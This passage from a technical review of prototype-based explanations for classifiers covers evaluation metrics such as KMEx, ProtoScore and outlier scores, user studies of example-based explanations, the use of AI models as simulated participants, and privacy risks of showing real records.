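KMEx turns a finished network into a prototype classifier. It keeps the network's internal features, runs k-means on the features of each class's training images and gives a new image the class of the nearest centre. None of its prototypes were ghosted, since k-means rarely leaves a centre without any cases. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all seven datasets. On STL-10 it reached 91.9 per cent, compared with 88.1 for ProtoPNet and 85.6 for ProtoVAE. At least on these datasets, a network did not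 need special training to classify well by prototypes.

### Measures to add to visual inspection

Researchers usually judged the prototypes in these networks by looking at them. Gautam and colleagues proposed three measures to supplement this. One is the share of ghosted prototypes. Another is the divergence between two maps of the pixels that mattered for a decision, one from the prototype network and one from an ordinary network of the same type. KMEx had the smallest divergence on every dataset (0.13 on MNIST, compared with 0.75 for ProtoPNet), which is unsurprising because it shares most of its calculations with the ordinary network.

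The third measure is for diversity. It converts each prototype's similarities to all the prototypes, including itself, into shares that add up to 1, and then calculates how evenly these shares are spread. A value near 0 means that each prototype resembles only itself, and a value near 1 means that the prototypes are all alike. Lower values are therefore better, unlike with the average distance between prototypes.

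The measure depends heavily on scale. If similarity is the negative of distance, two prototypes at distance 1 score 0.84. If all of a network's internal distances become ten times larger, the same two prototypes score less than 0.001, although their relation to the data is the same. Gautam and colleagues say the measure shows how well a network achieves diversity by its own definition. Its values are therefore hard to compare across networks. KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets, which may partly reflect the size of the distances in its feature space.

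They also ran a test that does not depend on the network's own scale. CelebA labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes, so they counted how many attributes appeared among the training images nearest to the prototypes. ProtoPNet's count never exceeded 32, however many prototypes it had. When they applied KMEx to the features of any of the networks, the count kept rising as they added prototypes. Most datasets have no such labels, and Gautam and colleagues write that people still need to look at the prototypes.

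### Prototype similarities as an outlier score

A network that compares every case with its prototypes also has what it needs to detect unusual cases. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, trained a prototype network to imitate an ordinary one. Its prototypes are real training images. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces the 30 per cent that matter least to the predictions with random new images of the same classes. The outlier score of a case is

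$$o = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

where the *u* are its *k* highest similarities to the prototypes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A case with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to its three nearest prototypes scores 0.2.

This works much like a search for criticisms, as the five cases A to E show. With B and D as prototypes and *k* = 2, A scores 0.4, C scores 0.5 and E scores 0.85, so E is the outlier, and it was also the criticism. When *k* includes all the prototypes, the outliers are the cases with the lowest average similarity to them, as are the BlackRock study's criticisms when similarity is measured by GAP proximities. Chong and colleagues applied the score only to test images, not to choose training cases to show people.

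The score worked very well on easy outliers. When the normal images were photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and classrooms, and the outliers were flowers, a randomly chosen flower scored higher than a randomly chosen scene up to 99.3 per cent of the time. A detector based on the ordinary network's confidence reached 93.4 per cent. Outliers made by drawing random strokes on the scenes were harder to detect, and the best result was 76.5 per cent.

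On images of body tissue, the score failed with outliers made by changing the colours. In seven of the nine settings, the figure was below 50 per cent, which means the recoloured images received more normal scores than the originals. The lowest was 22.4 per cent. The two exceptions, at about 82 per cent, averaged the similarities to all the prototypes instead of the nearest one or the nearest 20. But for one of those two designs, averaging over all the prototypes cut the result for flowers from 99.3 to 73.9 per cent. The best *k* depends on the kind of outlier, which a user does not know in advance.

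### ProtoScore

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, introduced ProtoScore, a benchmark for prototype networks that focuses on time series such as heart recordings. They started from Co-12, a published list of twelve desirable properties of explanations, kept the seven that a computer can usefully score for prototypes, and added two of their own. They left out context and coherence because these depend on users' needs and prior beliefs, which only studies with people can assess.

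ProtoScore converts every case into the network's internal features, then uses k-means to divide each class into 2 to 15 clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when cases are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. It then compares the prototypes with these clusters. Each of its nine scores is meant to run from 0 (poor) to 1 (best).

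The table also gives results for ECG200, a set of normal and abnormal heartbeat recordings. Monke and colleagues trained five networks with each of two methods, MAP and MSP, and used four prototypes every time.

| Score | Calculation | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of cases for which the network predicts the same class as for their prototype | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | exp(−average distance between matching prototypes from separate training runs) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
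| Continuity | exp(−average distance between a case's prototypes before and after adding slight noise) | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Covariate complexity | Silhouette score of the prototypes | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Compactness | exp(−0.08 × (number of prototypes − 1)) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | exp(−average distance from a case to its nearest prototype) | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 |
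| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near their centre | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Cohesion of latent space | Silhouette score of the clusters | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 |
| **Total** | Average of the nine | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

### Where the totals come from

Monke and colleagues conclude that MAP is better at producing good prototypes. Its average total is 0.66, compared with 0.59 for MSP. But the whole difference comes from input completeness, on which MSP scored 0 in four of its five networks. Both methods average 0.66 on the other eight scores, and the best single network on those eight is one of MSP's, at 0.70.

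Input completeness is important, and prototypes outside every cluster are poor representatives. But the score counts a cluster as covered only if a prototype is closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's cases are on average, so a prototype just outside that limit counts the same as one far away.

The number of clusters also limits input completeness. ProtoScore found six clusters in the first MAP network, so four prototypes could cover at most four of them, which gives MAP's score of 0.67. MAP's other input completeness scores are what four prototypes would get with five, six or seven clusters. Six well-placed prototypes in that first network would raise input completeness to 1 and lower compactness from 0.79 to 0.67. If nothing else changed, the total would rise by about 0.02. Weighting the scores equally therefore implies a judgement about how many prototypes are worth showing,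 which Monke and colleagues did not test on people.

A poor classifier can also get a perfect correctness score. A network that put every recording in the same class would score 1, because its prediction for each case would match its prediction for the prototype. MSP's three perfect scores came from the three MSP networks with the highest validation loss, the average error on cases held back from training. Monke and colleagues report the loss next to the scores and advise readers to consider both.

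Four of the nine scores depend on the scale of the network's internal features. Halving all of a network's internal distances and adjusting its later layers to match would not change its predictions or explanations. But for the first MAP network, it would raise confidence from 0.67 to 0.82, consistency from 0.28 to 0.53 and continuity from 0.98 to 0.99, and lower contrastivity from 0.43 to 0.22. The total would rise from 0.65 to 0.67, while totals among the MAP networks range only from 0.65 to 0.68. The printed formula for contrastivity also has no upper limit, although Monke and colleagues say that none of their scores can exceed 1.

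Monke and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a weakness in a property that matters for a particular use, and they suggest letting users set the weights. For ECG200, someone who needs prototypes that represent all the recordings should look at input completeness rather than the total.

### The same names for different quantities

Yampolsky and colleagues use some of the same words as ProtoScore. This table matches the scores by what they measure.

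| Quantity | In Yampolsky and colleagues' study | In ProtoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prototypes | No score | Compactness |
| Distance from cases to their prototype | Compactness (low is good) | Confidence (high is good) |
| Distance between prototypes | Diversity | Contrastivity |
| Isolation of a single example | Outlier score and OOD distance | No score |
| Agreement of class labels | F1, against the true labels | Correctness, against the network's own predictions |

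Suppose B and D are again the prototypes for the five cases. The average distance from a case to its nearest prototype is 0.24, which is what Yampolsky and colleagues call compactness. ProtoScore's formula would turn this distance into a confidence of 0.79. ProtoScore's own compactness depends on the number of prototypes, so it would be 0.92 for these two, compared with 1 for one prototype, 0.79 for four and 0.49 for ten. The two studies' compactness values can't be compared directly, because the first is a distance, where lower is better, and the second is a score based on a count, where higher is better.

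"Confidence" is also a misleading name, because it usually means the probability a classifier gives to its answer. Monke and colleagues justify the name by arguing that, when a network assigns each case the class of its nearest prototype, closeness to that prototype indicates how certain the answer is. But the score, like compactness, ignores other classes, so a case close to prototypes of two classes would get high confidence even though the network could easily have assigned it to the other class.

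*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* introduces QuanProto, a software library with 22 measures, 13 of them new, for networks whose prototypes are parts of images. It groups the measures under names that include compactness, contrastivity and covariate complexity. The paper rates PIPNet the most interpretable and robust of the three networks it tested. Score names can be confusing because different papers define them differently. Dreyer and colleagues use "coverage" for how often images match the right prototype, while Bien and Tibshirani used it for the number of cases inside a prototype's ball.

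### What the new scores leave out

None of ProtoScore's nine scores assesses criticisms. Monke and colleagues examined outliers only to check that the benchmark responds sensibly. When they added noise to 3 per cent of the cases in one dataset, correctness, continuity and confidence each fell by at most 3 percentage points for networks trained on the clean data. The check succeeded, but it also suggests that a set of prototypes can represent a few odd cases badly and still get a good total score.

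Karolczak and Stefanowski object that ProtoScore prioritizes how well prototypes distinguish the classes over how well they reflect the shape of the data. They want standard measures of how well prototypes cover the regions where data occur, and say the existing ones are in their infancy. The objection is partly fair. Input completeness and confidence measure how well the prototypes fit the data, and input completeness decided the ECG200 comparison. But input completeness depends on clusters that k-means finds in the network's own features. If the network gives two different kinds of heartbeat similar features, the score cannot show that one of them has no prototype.

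Karolczak and Stefanowski also point out that there is no benchmark for tabular data in which the right concepts are known in advance. They propose artificial datasets with known patterns built in, so that researchers can check whether a method finds them. Monke and colleagues suggest similar datasets with known clusters and prototypes, but say that these should not replace tests on real data.

A good score for geometry also does not prove that a prototype explains the decision. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging and analyses 101 of them in detail. Only 26 of the 101 give people explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful to the network. Many of the 101 use prototypes for tasks such as outlining organs, where nobody needs to see them,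 which partly explains why so few offer explanations. The scarcity of faithfulness tests is more worrying, because the 26 studies do offer explanations.

Le and colleagues point out that in a deep network, the features for one patch of an image can depend on pixels well outside that patch. A doctor might see a box around a lesion next to a similar lesion from a past patient, while the network was responding partly to a text marker at the edge of the scan. Removing the matched region and measuring how much the prediction changes would help detect this. It would not show whether the matched lesion means anything to a doctor. For that, Le and colleagues recommend studies in which clinicians read the images.

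## Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested their examples on people. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, cite a review in which only about 1 per cent of papers on explaining decisions with past cases included adequate user tests.

Existing experiments measure different abilities. In some, people predict what the classifier will answer. In others, they make a decision with its help or judge whether it has made a mistake. Examples can improve one of these abilities and harm another. The comparison group also affects what can be concluded. If people who see examples do better than people who see nothing, the improvement may have come from seeing the classifier's answer alongside the examples, or any cases from the data might have helped.

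### The 2016 pilot

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic, which picks typical and atypical examples by comparing distributions, on four men. In each question, the men saw six groups of animal photographs, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new photograph came from. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

Each participant worked under four conditions, in an order that varied by person. In one condition, they saw 100 photographs of each species. In the other three, they saw the same smaller number of photographs, so adding criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes.

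| What people saw | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Minutes per question | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Prototypes only | 75 | 41 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Random photographs | 55 | 38 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| All photographs | 56 | 33 | 1.86 | 0.67 |

People were more accurate with well-chosen photographs than with random ones or the full collection. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. People were fastest with prototypes alone, and adding criticisms made them about a third slower.

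The accuracy gain from criticisms is much less certain. If the standard deviations describe the spread among the four participants, an average of 75 per cent with a deviation of 41 means at least one man scored below 25 per cent with prototypes alone. The other three must then have averaged over 90 per cent, so one person's bad results could account for the whole gap between 75 and 87.5. There were 72 scored answers, or about 18 per condition. Even if every answer were independent, a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 150 per condition. A slide from Kim's talk lists three participants, not four.

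It is also unclear what the task measured. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results, but they describe the task as naming the group a photograph belongs to. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the task as predicting the answers of a classifier that compares images by a network's internal features. The two tasks have different correct answers whenever that classifier is wrong, which is when an explanation matters most.

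A reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper suspected that random criticisms might have worked as well, and the question is still open. The pilot had a condition with random photographs alone, but none that combined prototypes with random photographs. Kim and colleagues planned a larger study of prototypes and criticisms together, but it does not seem to have appeared. The closest later test is the user study in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, where adding MMD-critic's criticisms to its prototypes did not help.

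### Predicting what the classifier will do

Tan and colleagues compared prototypes drawn from ensembles of decision trees with feature scores based on Shapley values. People predicted the classifier's output better with the prototypes (p ≈ 0.035). This result does not show that well-chosen examples are better than random ones.

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, people looked at images from two classes, predicted whether a classifier would label each one correctly, and chose the label they thought was right. Some also saw each image's nearest neighbours, the images that the network's early layers represented most similarly. These people made better predictions, and the improvement appeared to depend on how similar the neighbours were to the image.

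In some cases, though, people who saw the neighbours were significantly less accurate about the image's true class, especially when the neighbours included images from the wrong class. They had apparently started to see the images as the classifier did. That is useful for an engineer who needs to know where a classifier will fail, but dangerous for a radiologist who is supposed to give an independent opinion.

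### Examples that make errors look right

Ford and colleagues studied this danger in two experiments, with 165 and 184 people, using a network that reads handwritten digits. Participants saw a digit with the network's answer and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the answer was correct. Some also saw the digit's three nearest neighbours from the training data, with their labels. The rest saw three unrelated digits instead.

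Examples did not change the ratings of correct answers, which averaged about 4.7 in the first experiment with or without them. They raised the ratings of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in that experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Both increases were statistically significant. Ford and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane found the same pattern.

The likely reason is that the examples were the image's nearest neighbours. When the network mistakes a 6 for a 0, these are 0s that look like 6s, so the mistake seems more reasonable. The effect is small, and ratings below 2 show that people still recognised the errors. The examples did not affect trust in the system as a whole, but people trusted it less when a higher share of the answers they saw were wrong.

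Almost everyone can read familiar digits, so people can easily overrule a network that misreads them. In Ford and Keane (2022), *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, 96 English speakers judged a network's answers on familiar digits and on digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Every answer came with three nearest neighbours as examples. With the Kannada digits, people took longer and found it harder to tell correct answers from errors. The study had no group without examples, so it cannot show whether the examples made the task easier or harder.

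Choosing different examples might reduce the problem. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that examples should clearly represent their class, not merely be close to the case. It cites an experiment by Delaney and colleagues in which people explained misclassifications by editing the images. They often changed more than necessary, and their edits moved the image towards the typical form of a class. On this argument, a person checking the misread 6 should see a typical 0, which would make the mistake obvious.

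### Making better decisions

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built *PROTOTEX*, a network that decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. It compares the sentence with learned prototypes and shows the user the training sentences closest to the prototypes that most influenced its decision. In the user study, people scored 50 per cent with these examples and 43.3 per cent with random examples; guessing would give 40 per cent. Das and colleagues conclude that the examples help non-experts recognise propaganda.

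Including random examples makes this a stronger design than a comparison with no explanation alone, because it shows how much of the gain comes from seeing any sentences at all. On these figures, random examples improved guessing by about 3 points and chosen examples by about 10, though people were still wrong half the time.

Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations improve decisions made with a classifier's advice, in an experiment summarised in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026). One task used a table of personal data and the other used short biographies. People worked without the classifier, with its advice and a display of the most important features, or with its advice and similar past cases. Only the similar cases improved performance. On the table of personal data, people who saw the feature display did worse than people who worked without the classifier.

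The control group had no advice, so the gain over that group combines the effects of the advice and the examples. The comparison with the feature display is more informative, since both groups had advice and only the explanation differed. However, the examples were nearest neighbours, so the result does not directly support prototypes, and it does not test criticisms.

*CoProNN* (2024) tested explanations based on prototypes of visual concepts with 34 participants. They tended to classify images more accurately with an explanation than with the classifier's answer alone, but the paper describes this only as a trend. Twenty of them said they understood the explanations without further instructions.

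### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of advice from the effect of explanations. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician each estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a network's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of training images that the network had matched to the scan.

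| Help given | Average error (days) | Standard deviation | Agreement with the network (%) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 4.3 | 35 | 3.18 |
| Network's estimate | 15.7 | 6.6 | 70 | 3.33 |
| Estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 4.2 | 73 | 3.39 |

The network's estimate clearly helped the clinicians (p = 0.008), but the further improvement from explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by a small but statistically significant amount. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues point out that clinicians do not train for this task, which makes it surprising that they did not rely on the network more.

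The study could have missed a modest benefit because it had only ten participants and used a test designed for separate groups, although the same people took part in every stage. Such a test usually makes small improvements harder to detect. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the change.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. One clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49 to 98 per cent when explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some clinicians became less accurate with explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (correlation 0.74).

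Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they define as following the network when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Clinicians did this 65.8 per cent of the time with the estimate alone and 69.2 per cent with explanations, a difference that was not significant. Trust did not rise either, and by the end of the study the clinicians were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

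### Training people on typical cases

Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, found that people classified new cases better after training on typical cases, an idealised version of the real mixture, than after training on the real mixture itself, even though the test used the real mixture. Learning algorithms, by contrast, normally do best when the training and test cases come from the same mixture.

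Giguère and Love's explanation is that people decide by recalling a few past cases, more or less at random. If the training included odd or ambiguous cases, people will sometimes recall one of those and make a mistake. When Giguère and Love changed optimal learning algorithms to recall cases in this unreliable way, the algorithms showed the same pattern as people.

*Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training* (Hornsby and Love, 2014) extended the idea to real images. Participants learned to tell normal mammograms from those with tumours, and one group trained only on images that an earlier test had found relatively clear. As the title indicates, this training improved their classification.

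These experiments support using prototypes and seem to be evidence against using criticisms. But participants had to learn from a long series of cases and remember them, while someone reading an explanation can look at all the examples at once, so recalling the wrong case is less of a problem. An idealised set of examples also leaves out the cases that a criticism would show, so it cannot prepare people for them.

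Other learning experiments suggest a compromise. People and animals often learn best when they start with easy cases and gradually move to hard ones. By analogy, an explanation could show only prototypes until the user understands the classes, then add criticisms. Kim and colleagues' pilot did not vary the order in this way.

### The argument for prototypes

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski make the fullest recent case for prototypes. They argue that people naturally judge a case by its resemblance to a typical one, and that this takes less effort than weighing the many numbers in a list of feature scores. They also cite experiments in which such scores made people worse at spotting a faulty model or more willing to accept wrong answers.

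Karolczak and Stefanowski also argue that prototypes, unlike feature scores and counterfactuals, show whether a decision rests on cases like those in the data. If a new case is far from every prototype, the classifier may be guessing. They therefore want explanations to start with prototypes, with the other methods available when someone needs to look more closely.

Prototypes are also expected to make people more careful. If the classifier's typical "high-risk patient" looks nothing like a doctor's idea of one, the doctor should stop and check. This can fail, as it did in the experiments by Ford and colleagues, where examples chosen for their closeness to the misread digit hid its mismatch with the predicted class. A typical member of that class might reveal the mismatch. Researchers could test this by showing people the same misclassified cases with either nearest neighbours or class prototypes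 and counting how many errors each group catches.

People often like explanations that use prototypes. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of people who use a bird identification app, 14 participants liked prototypes best of the kinds of explanation shown, partly because the display marked the matching parts of the bird. Some still found certain prototypes ambiguous.

People can like an explanation that is inaccurate. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 people on a website that guesses what they are drawing. Those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Drawings from other classes did not always have this effect, because they exposed the system's limits. A designer who measured only satisfaction would choose the similar drawings, and people would learn less about where the system fails.

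Karolczak and Stefanowski write that the theoretical benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings", and that computer scientists carry out most evaluations, which often rely on user satisfaction. They want psychologists to help design tests that use real tasks, including tests of whether an explanation makes people think harder when the model is wrong.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

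Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could take the place of participants. Their paper, published in November 2026, adapts five earlier human studies, including one by Chen and colleagues, for 14 models that accept both text and images. They asked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, since they did not expect the models to reproduce people's scores. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

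The average correlation across all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest, at 0.88. On the adaptation of Chen and colleagues' personal-data task, all 14 models had a positive correlation, averaging 0.67.

That task had only three conditions, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. People did best with examples, then with no advice, then with the feature display. Four models reproduced this order exactly and one nearly did. The other nine had a correlation of 0.5, which means two neighbouring conditions were swapped. If these were the top two, the model did better without advice than with examples, which reverses the main human finding. A random order would also give a positive correlation half the time.

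Kenny and colleagues left the biography task out of their main analysis because the models answered it so well without help that explanations could improve their results only slightly. In a study where users tried to improve a classifier, two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.5.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a model will rank two explanations correctly if the gap between them in human results is larger than the difference between the model's errors on them. The method is therefore most reliable when the explanations are very different and the effects are large. It is poorly suited to comparing MMD-critic's criticisms with random ones, because both conditions show similar pictures and the effect may be small. None of the five studies tested criticisms.

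They recommend using the models to shortlist explanations before a pilot with real people, and suggest starting with about 100 simulated responses. They do not expect the models to replace user testing.

### The privacy of the people shown

Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that showing real patients' or borrowers' records as prototypes creates serious privacy risks under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. An attacker could use other data to link a record to a person, or learn that a particular person was in the training set. Being in the training set can itself be sensitive information, for example if the set contains only patients with one disease.

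Criticisms probably carry a greater privacy risk than prototypes. Many people may fit the description of an indebted applicant in his fifties, but the deep-sea diver may be the only one in the bank's files, so someone who knows her could recognize her even with her name removed.

Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes that satisfy differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and is the basis of Carlini and colleagues' privacy measure. The approach suits prototypes, but it could not reliably reproduce a criticism that depends on a single record, such as the diver. Groups that the prototypes miss, such as the dogs in costumes, would be easier to protect because they contain several cases.

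Synthetic prototypes would also need the plausibility tests that researchers designed for generated examples.

### Do the scores predict whether people benefit?

No published experiment appears to link the outlier score, OOD distance, compactness or diversity of a set of examples to how well people perform after seeing the examples. Yampolsky and colleagues report these scores but no test with people, and Kim and colleagues' pilot did not use them.

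Such a link can be measured. Kenny and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Tominaga and colleagues in which people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and rated how willing they would be to follow various suggestions for getting one. The size of the suggested changes correlated moderately with their ratings, so a simple distance partly predicted how people responded.

Results so far suggest that the answer would depend on the task. *Won't you see my neighbor?* found that neighbours improved people's predictions of the classifier's output but sometimes harmed their own judgement, so a low distance could be good for one purpose and bad for another. An average would also hide that the same explanations helped some of Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians and hindered others.

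A direct test would give people sets of examples of equal size that differ in one score, along with random sets for comparison. It would then separately measure whether people predict the classifier's outputs, make good decisions and catch its errors. To test criticisms, one group would see prototypes with chosen criticisms and another would see the same prototypes with random cases.
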